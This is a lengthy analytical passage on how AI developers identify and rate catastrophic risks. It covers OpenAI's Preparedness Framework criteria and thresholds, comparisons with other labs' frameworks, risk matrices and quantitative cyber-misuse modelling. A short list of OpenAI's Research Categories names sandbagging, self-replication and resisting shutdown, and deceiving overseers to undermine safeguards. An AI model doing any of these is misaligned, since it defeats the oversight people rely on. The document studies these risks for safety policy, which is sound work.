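Koessler and Schuett's strongest recommendation for finding risks was to sort known ones into a taxonomy, a set of categories, and look for gaps. One existing taxonomy classifies global catastrophes by the system they affect, how they spread and why people fail to prevent them. It included AI only as a weapon, but Koessler and Schuett used its categories to come up with a different scenario that might not have occurred to them otherwise, in which food supplies collapse because people have trusted AI systems too much. They warned that any single taxonomy will miss risks and advised companies to keep at least two. Building one takes effort; Google DeepMind's taxonomy of language-model risks had 23 authors.

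Researchers have since begun to combine these approaches. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) choose scenarios by sorting threats by actor, target and *vector*, or means of attack. For the exam, the actor might be a pupil or an older sibling, the target a computer or a cabinet, and the vector theft or deception. Some of the eight combinations are more plausible than others, and the analysts would pick a few to represent the rest. This makes their choices easier to check than a list of whatever came to mind. Later steps attach numbers to each scenario. Murray and colleagues don't claim that the method works for more diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption to jobs.

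A 2025 study of cyberattacks by Rodriguez and colleagues used a kill chain developed by the defence company Lockheed Martin and more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI. In representative attacks, experts identified the bottlenecks, which the study defined as steps that use at least 10% of an attacker's total resources. The researchers then measured how much AI reduced the resources needed for those steps. This is a good way to connect scenarios with uplift because it focuses on the steps where help would matter most to an attacker. It still depends on past incidents, so it is less useful for kinds of attack that nobody has recorded.

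AI can also help people produce test cases. Of the 104 papers reviewed by Feffer and colleagues, 42 combined human-style trial and error with AI, often by having a model write the prompts. Developers can produce far more tests this way, but more tests don't necessarily cover more kinds of harm. Feffer and colleagues pointed out that some systems evaluate the results using classifiers trained on existing collections of offensive replies, which contain only certain types of offence. A developer using such a system could run thousands of new tests and still check only for those types.

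Companies have adopted some of this structure. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how a Microsoft team used a common threat-modelling scheme across its exercises. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) says the company uses threat modelling to identify how people could turn AI capabilities into weapons, where different attackers face bottlenecks, and how models might provide uplift. OpenAI also works on shared threat models with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-backed nonprofit. Sharing threat models could help a company find threats its own staff had missed, but it could also spread the same blind spots across the industry.

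### Why brainstorming is still useful

Structured methods start from ideas that people already have. An attack tree starts from a goal that someone has to think of, and people building a taxonomy usually begin by collecting the risks they already know about. Koessler and Schuett recommend brainstorming and group discussion as a starting point for developing scenarios. Replacing brainstorming altogether would therefore be difficult, and much of the difference between the two approaches is in what people do with their ideas afterwards.

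Some evidence also supports open-ended testing. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The six cases came from published reports, which may favour successful exercises, but the findings are still a good reason to leave testers some freedom.

A structured method can also give people false confidence. The participants who failed to notice the missing causes of car trouble were looking at a fault tree, which is a structured method. A completed HAZOP table might be even more reassuring because every box is filled, but it would have no box for a step the team forgot to describe.

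The evidence that structured methods find more risks is also limited. STPA's inventors claim that it identifies more causes of accidents than other techniques, but Koessler and Schuett note that its advantage is contested and that it may find different causes instead of additional ones. They also report little evidence that scenarios developed through formal scenario analysis come true. These findings come from other industries, and a method that works on aircraft brakes may not anticipate new uses of AI.

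The most sensible approach is probably to combine open-ended brainstorming with structured methods. People could write down their ideas separately, before seeing the developer's categories. The developer could then sort the ideas into a taxonomy to look for gaps, analyse the most serious ones step by step, and give the results to new people who are free to ignore the structure. This process could still miss some risks, but it would reduce most of the weaknesses described above with modest effort.

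Companies' published policies contain little of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against practices from other high-risk industries. OpenAI had the highest overall score for identifying risks, at 32%, and Meta did best on modelling how a risk could lead to harm, partly because it publishes concrete threat scenarios. But all 12 companies scored 10% or less on finding previously unknown risks, where the criteria included open-ended red-teaming.

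The scores measure written commitments, so they may understate what a company does. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in 2022 but got no credit for it because it wasn't clear that the practice had continued. The assessment also predates the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy.

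## Risk categories and capability thresholds

A developer can't test for every misuse scenario before each release, so OpenAI groups scenarios by the ability an attacker would need. For example, holding a hospital to ransom and shutting down a power grid may both require breaking into well-defended computers, so one set of hacking tests is relevant to both.

In its beta framework, OpenAI gave three reasons for assessing each field separately. Engineers can adapt a model to one field, such as biology, to see the worst it could do there. Specialists in that field can design the tests. Safeguards can target one kind of help without restricting the model everywhere.

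OpenAI admitted that the categories would interact and that it had grouped some risks partly for convenience. For example, the power-grid attack it suggested to Challenge entrants requires both malware and a way to trick staff into installing it. The beta placed tests of this trickery, known as social engineering, under persuasion. After OpenAI removed the persuasion category, social engineering appeared in its list of categories only in the definition of long-range autonomy.

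### Five criteria for tracking a capability

In version 2, OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category if it creates a risk that meets five criteria. OpenAI has explained how it judged only a few capabilities, so most examples in this table are illustrative.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | A scenario that passes | A scenario that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | A person with basic biology training, who keeps getting stuck, uses a model's advice to finish making a known weapon | AI causes plane crashes, with no account of how |
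| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for the harm | A model gives expert help with laboratory problems, which biologists can score | A model helps someone build a nuclear weapon, which nobody can fully study without classified information |
| Severe | The harm could reach OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | A cyberattack cuts off electricity across several countries for weeks | A ransom attack costs one company $1 billion |
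| Net new | The same actor could not do it at the same scale and cost with existing tools | A person with basic training makes a known biological weapon | A government laboratory that has made such weapons for years makes another |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it from unfolding | A pathogen spreads before doctors have a vaccine | Poor financial advice from models costs savers hundreds of billions over 20 years, while regulators have time to act |

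The "net new" criterion depends heavily on who the attacker is. Both of the table's examples involve the same weapon, which a government laboratory could already make but someone with basic training could not. OpenAI suggests the tools of 2021 as the baseline.

Under the last criterion, a harm that takes years to develop can still qualify if nobody could stop it. OpenAI applied this reasoning to AI self-improvement, which it called plausible, net new and "potentially irremediable" because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be hard to track.

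A scenario must meet all five criteria to be listed. This keeps the list short, but it can exclude a very severe risk, most clearly nuclear weapons, for failing a criterion unrelated to severity.

### Tracked and Research Categories

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests for all three before each release that the framework covers. It also maintains a threat model for each category, which the Safety Advisory Group has to approve, and prepares safeguards for when a model reaches a threshold.

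*Research Categories* are areas that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet the criteria for tracking. There are five:

- *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it
- sandbagging
- *autonomous replication and adaptation*, which includes surviving, making copies of itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources
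- *undermining safeguards*, for instance by deceiving the people or models that oversee it
- nuclear and radiological threats

For these areas, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, work on better tests, and publish summaries of its findings "where feasible". The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and can recommend changes. These areas have no High or Critical thresholds, so research in one of them doesn't automatically hold up a release.

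Some of the areas can still affect a release indirectly. If a model has reached High or Critical in a Tracked Category and can also undermine safeguards, OpenAI says its case for the safeguards should still hold given that ability. For nuclear threats, OpenAI may strengthen safeguards after consulting the US government. It already trains models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons and tests whether they refuse.

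OpenAI moved nuclear threats out of the Tracked Categories because the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified and an attacker would also need nuclear material and specialised equipment. Secrecy makes the model's contribution harder to measure, and the need for materials makes an attack less plausible. OpenAI doesn't say which of its criteria for Tracked Categories led to the move.

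### The biological and chemical thresholds

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical risk if its help would enable a "novice" to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The help has to make a meaningful difference compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

A model that saves an expert a week of work doesn't reach High on that evidence alone, because the expert isn't a novice. A model that explains the science well but leaves a novice unable to finish doesn't reach High either. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3%, it would be unclear from the wording whether it had "enabled" the attack, because OpenAI gives no number for "meaningful".

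A model reaches the Critical threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new pathogen in the class that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention treats as most dangerous. The second is that, when connected to laboratory tools, it could complete the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. The second condition includes existing threats because automation could remove the need for expertise.

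The wording on automation covers biological threats but doesn't mention chemical ones. OpenAI says it prioritizes biological tests because biological threats could be more severe, and it uses those tests as indicators for the whole category. This is a sensible use of limited time, but a model unusually good at chemistry could get too low a rating.

OpenAI narrowed these thresholds in 2025. Under the beta, a model reached High if it helped an expert develop any new kind of threat, because OpenAI regarded even a weak one as an early sign of catastrophic threats. Version 2 counts only highly dangerous new threats, and a model that enables them is rated Critical. Under the beta, a model was also rated Critical if it let anyone, even someone with no training, create a known threat. Version 2 has no direct equivalent, so a model that made known weapons much easier to produce could stay at High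 unless it did all the work itself.

### The cybersecurity thresholds

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that currently limit the scale of cyber operations. The threshold doesn't specify an attacker. OpenAI's two examples are automating a complete attack on "reasonably hardened" targets, meaning ones with decent defences, and automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in real operations.

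OpenAI's concern here is that attacks people already carry out could become much more common if they needed less skilled labour. The corresponding tier in OpenAI's legal companion document identifies the attackers, describing substantial uplift to "small organizations". This makes the threat easier to picture but does not specify how much help an individual would have to receive.

Whether a model meets the threshold can also depend on how strictly one reads "end-to-end". In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, AI did most of the work but people made a few important decisions. Under a strict reading, that campaign wouldn't show that the model could automate a complete attack, though under a looser one it came close enough to remove the bottleneck. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expressed moderate worry about version 2's thresholds, "especially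 for cyber".

A vague cybersecurity threshold could delay safeguards against misaligned models as well as protections against criminals. Of OpenAI's three High thresholds, only this one lists such safeguards, which OpenAI requires when it uses a model that reaches the threshold on a large scale internally.

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things on its own. The first is to use suitable tools to find *zero-days*, flaws that a software maker doesn't yet know about, and develop working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many well-defended critical systems. The second is to devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

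OpenAI made the condition on zero-days easier to meet in 2025. The beta required a model to find them "across all software projects", while version 2 requires it to find them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". This is an improvement because nobody could test the beta's condition, and a threshold is useless if no model can be shown to reach it.

The word "many" still requires judgement. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, its evidence included working attacks that the model had built from new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Two products are not obviously "many" systems, although browsers and operating systems are on almost every computer. OpenAI based the rating on its whole investigation, including automated tests.

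Under version 2, a Critical rating in any Tracked Category requires OpenAI to stop further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

### Why OpenAI dropped Low and Medium

OpenAI planned to score a model on the beta's four levels, both with and without safeguards, by running the same evaluations on different versions of it. The versions without safeguards would include some that engineers had trained for a particular misuse, and OpenAI would use their scores to plan its security and safeguards.

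The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rated a model High if it could help a beginner make a biological weapon, and Medium if it improved an expert's ability to create a known threat. After OpenAI trained a High model to refuse, the model might score Medium, and OpenAI could release it. That score would mean that the safeguards seemed to work, not that the model could help only experts. Someone who found a way around the safeguards could still use the original ability.

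Version 2's separate assessment of safeguards avoids this confusion. OpenAI also makes clear that reducing risk generally doesn't require making the model less capable.

OpenAI said it dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had no operational role. That is largely true, because it could release a model at either level. Release depended on the boundary between Medium and High, which remains as the High threshold.

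But the lower levels could also show that risk was rising. In the beta version of its framework, OpenAI said that watching gradations of risk would help it "get in front of escalating threats". Medium in cybersecurity, for example, included a model that more than doubled an operator's speed on important tasks. Readers could have taken a move from Low to Medium as a sign that High might be getting closer. OpenAI still publishes its test results, but readers now have to judge for themselves how close a model is to High.

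OpenAI's legal companion document brought some of this back in May 2026 by dividing biological and cyber risks into three tiers. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat much of the wording of High and Critical. Tier 1 is a broad category that covers everything below Tier 2. In biology, it includes both models that are barely more useful than a search engine and models that give experts a small amount of help, so a model could improve a good deal and still be in Tier 1.

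### Persuasion as a test of the criteria

OpenAI's beta framework also had four levels for persuasion. A Medium model was as persuasive as typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece, while a High model matched a "country-wide change agent". A Critical model could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and OpenAI warned that it could be a powerful weapon for controlling countries and interfering with democracy.

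Version 2 removed the persuasion category, even though most Challenge entrants had stressed that risk. OpenAI said that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of them need solutions across society. It announced that it would handle them through limits on political campaigning, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave.

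OpenAI didn't say which criterion persuasion fails. Persuasion seems to pass the net new test, since the beta noted that models could make persuasive content at almost no cost. It more likely fails on severity, because OpenAI measures severe harm in deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, and a manipulated election might cause none of these directly. The harm might also build up slowly enough for people to respond.

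In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi called OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but didn't think society could cope with a model at the beta's Critical level, even with advance warning. He thought OpenAI should also remain responsible at the High level. More broadly, he argued that a company has to track risks "long before they become problems", so the limited harm from today's models is a poor reason to stop measuring.

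OpenAI makes a better argument in its legal companion document, where persuasion returned under the name "harmful manipulation". OpenAI writes that monitoring how people use a model may work better than testing it before release. This makes sense for influence campaigns, since their effect depends on who runs them and how many people they reach. Monitoring is much less useful once OpenAI has published a model's weights, because other people can then run it on their own computers. OpenAI sets no tiers for manipulation in the document and calls its approach "exploratory".

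OpenAI also reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. One of them is human agency, which means models should help users make their own decisions. CNA also reported that OpenAI admitted its current models don't fully reflect the new version. Rules like these may make a model less manipulative, but they don't measure how persuasive it could be for someone who got around them.

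OpenAI can reasonably argue that persuasion doesn't belong among the Tracked Categories, given its definition of severe harm. But it has not explained why persuasion isn't a Research Category, since those categories exist for capabilities that don't meet the criteria for Tracked Categories.

### Risks that nobody can measure yet

A more general objection to the measurability criterion is that OpenAI won't track a risk until it has a test for it, even if the risk is severe. Nuclear weapons are a fairly good example, since nobody doubts that they could cause severe harm. The least understood risks could therefore receive the weakest protection.

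OpenAI seems to have added the measurability criterion itself. Meta's 2025 framework, which informed OpenAI's list, has close equivalents of the other four criteria but not of this one.

A threshold triggers safeguards only if someone can tell when a model has reached it, so OpenAI needs a test for each threshold. Without one, the company would have to guess, and it might withhold useful models unnecessarily or release models that have crossed the threshold without the required safeguards.

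OpenAI answers the objection with Research Categories, which give staff a reason to study a risk they can't yet test for. OpenAI says it could move such a risk into the Tracked Categories as the research matures. This is reasonable as long as the research makes progress, but version 2 sets no deadlines for it, so an area could remain a Research Category for years while models improved.

OpenAI writes in its companion document that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. It could do the same for some Research Categories by writing provisional thresholds and requiring extra safeguards whenever it was unclear whether a model had crossed them. This would waste a lot of effort if most of the alarms turned out to be false, but it would give the risks that are hardest to measure some influence over release decisions.

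### How other developers set their thresholds

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also use written thresholds, but the thresholds describe different things. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026, has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, uses *critical capability levels*, at which a model could pose a severe risk without safeguards. Meta's 2025 framework starts from catastrophic outcomes and bases its thresholds on how much a model would help someone bring them about. Meta revised the framework in 2026 and renamed it the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, so the table shows its earlier approach.

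| Framework | Biological and chemical misuse | Cyber misuse | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: a novice can create a known threat. Critical: an expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can make a biological threat by itself | High: the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: it finds and exploits zero-days in many critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack by itself | No threshold |
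| Anthropic, February 2026 | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, potentially catastrophic weapons. CB-2: significant help for more capable groups to do so with weapons that could be far more damaging than past catastrophes | No formal threshold | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough uplift for people with low to medium resources to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Enough uplift in high-impact cyberattacks to add to expected harm on a severe scale | The ability to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings, adding to expected harm on a severe scale |
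| Meta, 2025 | Outcomes include the spread of known weapons to less skilled people and the development of new ones by experts | Outcomes include automated break-ins at well-protected companies and large-scale fraud | No separate threshold |

CB-1 is close to OpenAI's High because both concern people with basic training. But Anthropic's wording covers using a weapon as well as making it, whereas OpenAI's covers only creating the threat. A model that helped someone make a weapon but not use it might reach High without reaching CB-1. CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical both concern novel threats, but only OpenAI has a separate condition for a model that does all the work alone.

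Google DeepMind's approach depends more on probability. Reviewers estimate *expected harm*, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its chance of happening, so they have to consider how likely people are to attempt an attack as well as what the model can do. Expected harm is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it requires estimates that are harder to check than a test score.

In Meta's 2025 framework, a model was High risk if it gave significant uplift towards a catastrophic scenario but not enough to make it possible. It was Critical if it would *uniquely* enable the scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk. If another company's model already enabled the same attack, Meta could argue that its own model wasn't unique. When deciding whether a model has reached High in biology, OpenAI compares it with the tools of 2021, which makes that argument harder to use.

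Because of these differences, the same model could cross one company's threshold and remain below another's. A High rating at OpenAI is not equivalent to a High rating at Meta. The gap is larger in the cyber column, since Anthropic can test a model's hacking skills without having a formal threshold for them. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold shows that a developer can choose to track persuasion, although writing a threshold is easier than testing for it reliably.

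### Whether version 2 is still current

OpenAI appears not to have published a successor to version 2 of its framework by the end of November 2026. In August, when it announced its plan to revise the framework, it said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current one.

OpenAI's later documents give some idea of what it might add. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI wants this documentation to become a *safety case*, a structured argument about the risks that is backed by evidence. The company said it was working on a framework for these practices.

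OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, organises protections by stage, from isolating models during research to guarding against misuse after release. The company's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November, proposes a starting point for safety standards that developers could share and argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

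These proposals put more weight on what a model might do during training, before any outsider can misuse it. They don't replace the definitions of High and Critical.

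## Scoring severity and probability

*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, which gives the expected harm:

expected harm = probability × severity

An attack with a 1% chance of killing 5,000 people and an attack with a 10% chance of killing 500 both have an expected harm of 50 deaths. Only the first would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

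### What the published ratings leave out

OpenAI makes very little use of severity or probability in its ratings. It uses severity only as a cut-off. Once a scenario could cause thousands of deaths, OpenAI applies the same thresholds whether the likely toll is 5,000 or 5 million.

OpenAI describes probability only in words. When it decides which capabilities to track, it asks whether there is a "plausible" path to severe harm, but people could call both a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-million chance plausible. Before a release, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the residual risk is low enough, and OpenAI doesn't give a number for how low it must be.

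The capability threshold stands in for both severity and probability. A model that reaches High gets safeguards because of what it can do, without anyone having to estimate how many people would try to misuse it or how often they would succeed. But as Murray and colleagues point out, a capability is only the source of a risk. If OpenAI published the weights of one High model and let only vetted biologists use another, the two would have the same rating but very different chances of contributing to an attack.

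Google DeepMind bases its cyber threshold on expected harm "at severe scale" but doesn't quantify that scale, so outsiders can't tell how much risk the company is willing to accept, known as its *risk tolerance*. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies on how well they define their risk tolerance, and all scored below 25%. A company that doesn't state a limit still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, and outsiders may not notice if the company later accepts more risk.

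### Risk matrices

Many organisations combine probability and severity in a *risk matrix*, a grid with bands of probability on one axis and severity on the other. An assessor picks the cell that fits and reads off a rating such as "medium" or "high". The table below shows part of an invented matrix, with the range of expected deaths each cell covers.

| Chance of the attack in a year | 1,000–10,000 deaths | 10,000–100,000 deaths |
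|---|---|---|
| 0.1–1% | 1–100 expected deaths | 10–1,000 expected deaths |
| 1–10% | 10–1,000 expected deaths | 100–10,000 expected deaths |

The top-left cell includes both a 0.1% chance of 1,000 deaths, which gives one expected death, and a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths, which gives 100. Both risks get the same rating, although the second is 100 times as large.

A matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose one attack has a 0.9% chance of killing 9,000 people, or 81 expected deaths, and another has a 1.1% chance of killing 1,100, or about 12. The second attack is the smaller risk, but it gets the higher rating because it falls in the row for more likely attacks.

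In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks. He also showed that when the most severe risks tend to be the least likely, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Misuse of AI probably fits that pattern, since small frauds are common and nobody has yet used a model to cause a catastrophe.

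Wider bands make these problems worse. Murray and colleagues describe a proposed ten-level matrix for AI, with bands that span whole orders of magnitude. Even so, a matrix has one advantage over a capability rating, because it requires the assessor to record a judgement of how likely the harm is.

### Calculating expected harm

For misuse, "probability" covers several things at once, including how many people try and how often they succeed. Murray and colleagues separate them:

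expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

Here is an invented example in which a new model makes an attack both more tempting and more likely to work.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Chance of success | 1% | 2% |
| Damage per success | $1 billion | $1 billion |
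| Expected harm per year | $0.2 billion | $0.6 billion |

The model adds $0.4 billion a year. Increasing only the number of attempts would have added $0.1 billion, and increasing only the chance of success would have added $0.2 billion. The remaining $0.1 billion comes from the two changes together, because the extra attempts also succeed more often. Assessing each effect separately and adding the results would miss a quarter of the increase.

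Murray and colleagues use logarithms in their cyber work to divide the increase between the factors, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Attempts rose by a factor of 1.5 and the chance of success by a factor of 2, so the total tripled. Attempts account for log 1.5 ÷ log 3, or 37%, of the increase, and the chance of success accounts for the other 63%. A developer with these figures might start with safeguards that make attacks less likely to work.

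An expected harm of $0.2 billion a year is an average. In most years attackers cause no damage, and occasionally they cause $1 billion. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 18% without the model and 45% with it. A government preparing for the attack might find those percentages more useful than the average.

The estimate also depends on how the company releases the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the harm by an *exposure scalar*, which is 1 when anyone can use the model through a public API. The scalar is lower when the company restricts access, and it can be higher when the company publishes the weights. If vetting users reduced the scalar to 0.25, the added harm in the example would fall from $0.4 billion to $0.1 billion. It is hard to know whether 0.25 is the right figure, and Anterola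 and colleagues say that their evidence is weakest on this point.

### Building a model of an attack

In December 2025, Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied this arithmetic to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They used the six-step method they had set out in a companion paper.

The researchers began by listing actors, targets and means of attack, which gave 560 combinations in the companion paper, far too many to analyse. They cut these to nine scenarios by preferring attacks with a historical record and removing unrealistic or very similar ones. The nine range from an amateur redirecting a company's invoice payments to a leading state's spies stealing weapons designs. The researchers also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a real difference. This makes sense for studying uplift, but it means the nine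 can't show how often AI helps attackers in general.

Next, they used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 objectives, to break each attack into the steps an attacker must complete. Each step's probability assumes the attacker has completed the previous one, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance of the whole attack succeeding. Where an attacker can try two independent routes, with chances p and q of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). For example, chances of 30% and 20% give a combined chance of 44%.

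The third step was to estimate a baseline in which attackers get no significant help from AI. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, the researchers assumed 10 criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year. They gave several steps of an attack an 80% or 90% chance of success, but because attackers have to complete every step, the overall chance was 6.4%. A successful attack cost the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery. Multiplying these figures gives roughly $102 million in losses a year.

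Even this baseline is uncertain, because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. One company put the average ransom payment at about $550,000 and another at $2.73 million, though for slightly different periods. Murray and colleagues had a specialist review each baseline. To check that reviewers were paying attention, they gave one reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified. He objected to all three, which is reassuring, but they tested only one person.

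For the fourth step, they looked for *key risk indicators*, measurements that give indirect evidence about risk. They considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. Benchmarks take much less effort than an uplift trial and can be run on any model, whereas a trial's results apply mainly to the model it tested.

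The benchmarks are sometimes a poor fit for the scenarios. Neither measures the ability to deceive people, though several of the scenarios depend on it. The researchers used Cybench to estimate how often victims would pay a ransom, reasoning that its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well an attacker could encrypt a victim's files. They acknowledged that neither benchmark was ideal for this.

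The last two steps were to ask experts how each factor would change as models solved harder benchmark tasks, and to combine their answers.

### Getting probabilities from experts

No records link benchmark scores to the number of successful computer break-ins, so Murray and colleagues used *expert elicitation*, a structured way of asking specialists for estimates. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. The experts worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses.

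Each expert estimated a group's chance of success when using a model, supposing that a given task was the hardest the model could solve. They did this for ten factors at five levels of difficulty, making 50 sets of estimates. Each set included the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between the two extremes. For example, an expert might give a best guess of 5%, a range of 2% to 12%, and 80% confidence in that range. Asking for the extremes as well as the best guess helps to reduce overconfidence.

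The experts used the IDEA protocol, a version of the Delphi method in which participants meet between two rounds of estimates. Superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) led an online discussion of where the experts' estimates differed. Direct discussion can expose misunderstandings quickly, but it may also give confident speakers more influence.

The researchers fitted a curve to each answer. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used a curve with this average:

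average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If the lowest possible number of attackers is 50, the most likely is 100 and the highest is 450, the average is 150, well above the most likely number because the highest is much further from it than the lowest. The totals in many risk estimates also have averages well above their most likely values, so it matters which of the two a company reports.

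To combine the experts' estimates, the researchers used *Monte Carlo simulation*, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values. The spread of results over many thousands of runs shows how uncertain the total is.

Taking all the values from one expert at a time matters because an expert who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about others. Suppose one expert expects 50 attempts with a 1% chance of success, or 0.5 successes, and another expects 200 attempts with a 4% chance, or 8 successes. Their forecasts average 4.25 successes. Averaging their attempts and percentages separately would give 125 attempts at 2.5%, or about 3.1 successes, which is lower because it ignores that the same expert gave both of the higher estimates.

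### How far the experts disagreed

The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't go above 100%, while a guess about the number of attackers has no upper limit. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder and the experts were imagining models that didn't exist yet.

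Murray and colleagues also checked whether the experts knew when their estimates were unusual. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has a reason to give a wider range, so the researchers measured the correlation between each expert's distance from the group and the width of their ranges. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ranges widened perfectly in step with the distance. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts adjusted well and others hardly at all. The measure doesn't show who was right, since the whole group could be wrong.

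A few answers suggest that the task was hard to follow. One expert estimated the risk with AI at a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline figure. Another gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty. With nine people in the study, one such mistake can noticeably affect the result.

Because the process took so long, the researchers used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to produce the estimates for all nine scenarios. They had it answer as five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds, and one human expert reviewed the answers for implausible values. In the one scenario that human experts had also estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

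These gaps multiply, so if one group's estimates are 40% lower than another's on each of four factors, its total is only about an eighth as large. The human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the human experts did, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because all five were the same model.

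### What the cyber study found

The results for the nine scenarios all come from the simulated experts. Murray and colleagues calculated them for the best AI available in October 2025, when the leading models solved 55% of the tasks on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, and for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task. Models have improved a lot since October 2025, so the figures from that month are already out of date.

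AI at the October 2025 level increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was for amateurs who send fraudulent emails, because models already help them research victims and write convincing messages. AI did not consistently help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones, or the reverse. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, although the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor.

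Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the researchers traced part of the fall to a flaw in the estimates. The baseline allowed for a small chance of very high values, while the simulated experts gave narrower ranges that left these out, which lowered the average. The fall is therefore not good evidence that AI made these attacks less dangerous.

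For ransomware attacks on smaller businesses, the study gives ranges. If the simulated experts' judgement is sound, there is a 5% chance that the true figure is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above it.

| Simulated experts' estimate | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups, October 2025 AI | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Attempts per group per year, October 2025 AI | 71 | 215 | 588 |
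| Chance of success, October 2025 AI | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Expected harm per year, October 2025 AI | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Expected harm per year, AI that solves every task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The average estimated risk in this scenario was higher with October 2025 AI than without it. The most likely figure with AI, $103 million, is almost the same as the $102 million baseline, but the two aren't comparable. The baseline multiplies single estimates together, whereas $103 million is the peak of a lopsided curve whose average is much higher.

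The high estimate for October 2025 AI is about 200 times the low one, a wider range than the 100-fold spread within one cell of the invented matrix. The calculation therefore hasn't made the risk any more certain, but it shows where the uncertainty comes from. The chance of success varies more than 30-fold and the number of attempts only about 8-fold, so a reader can look for better evidence on the chance of success.

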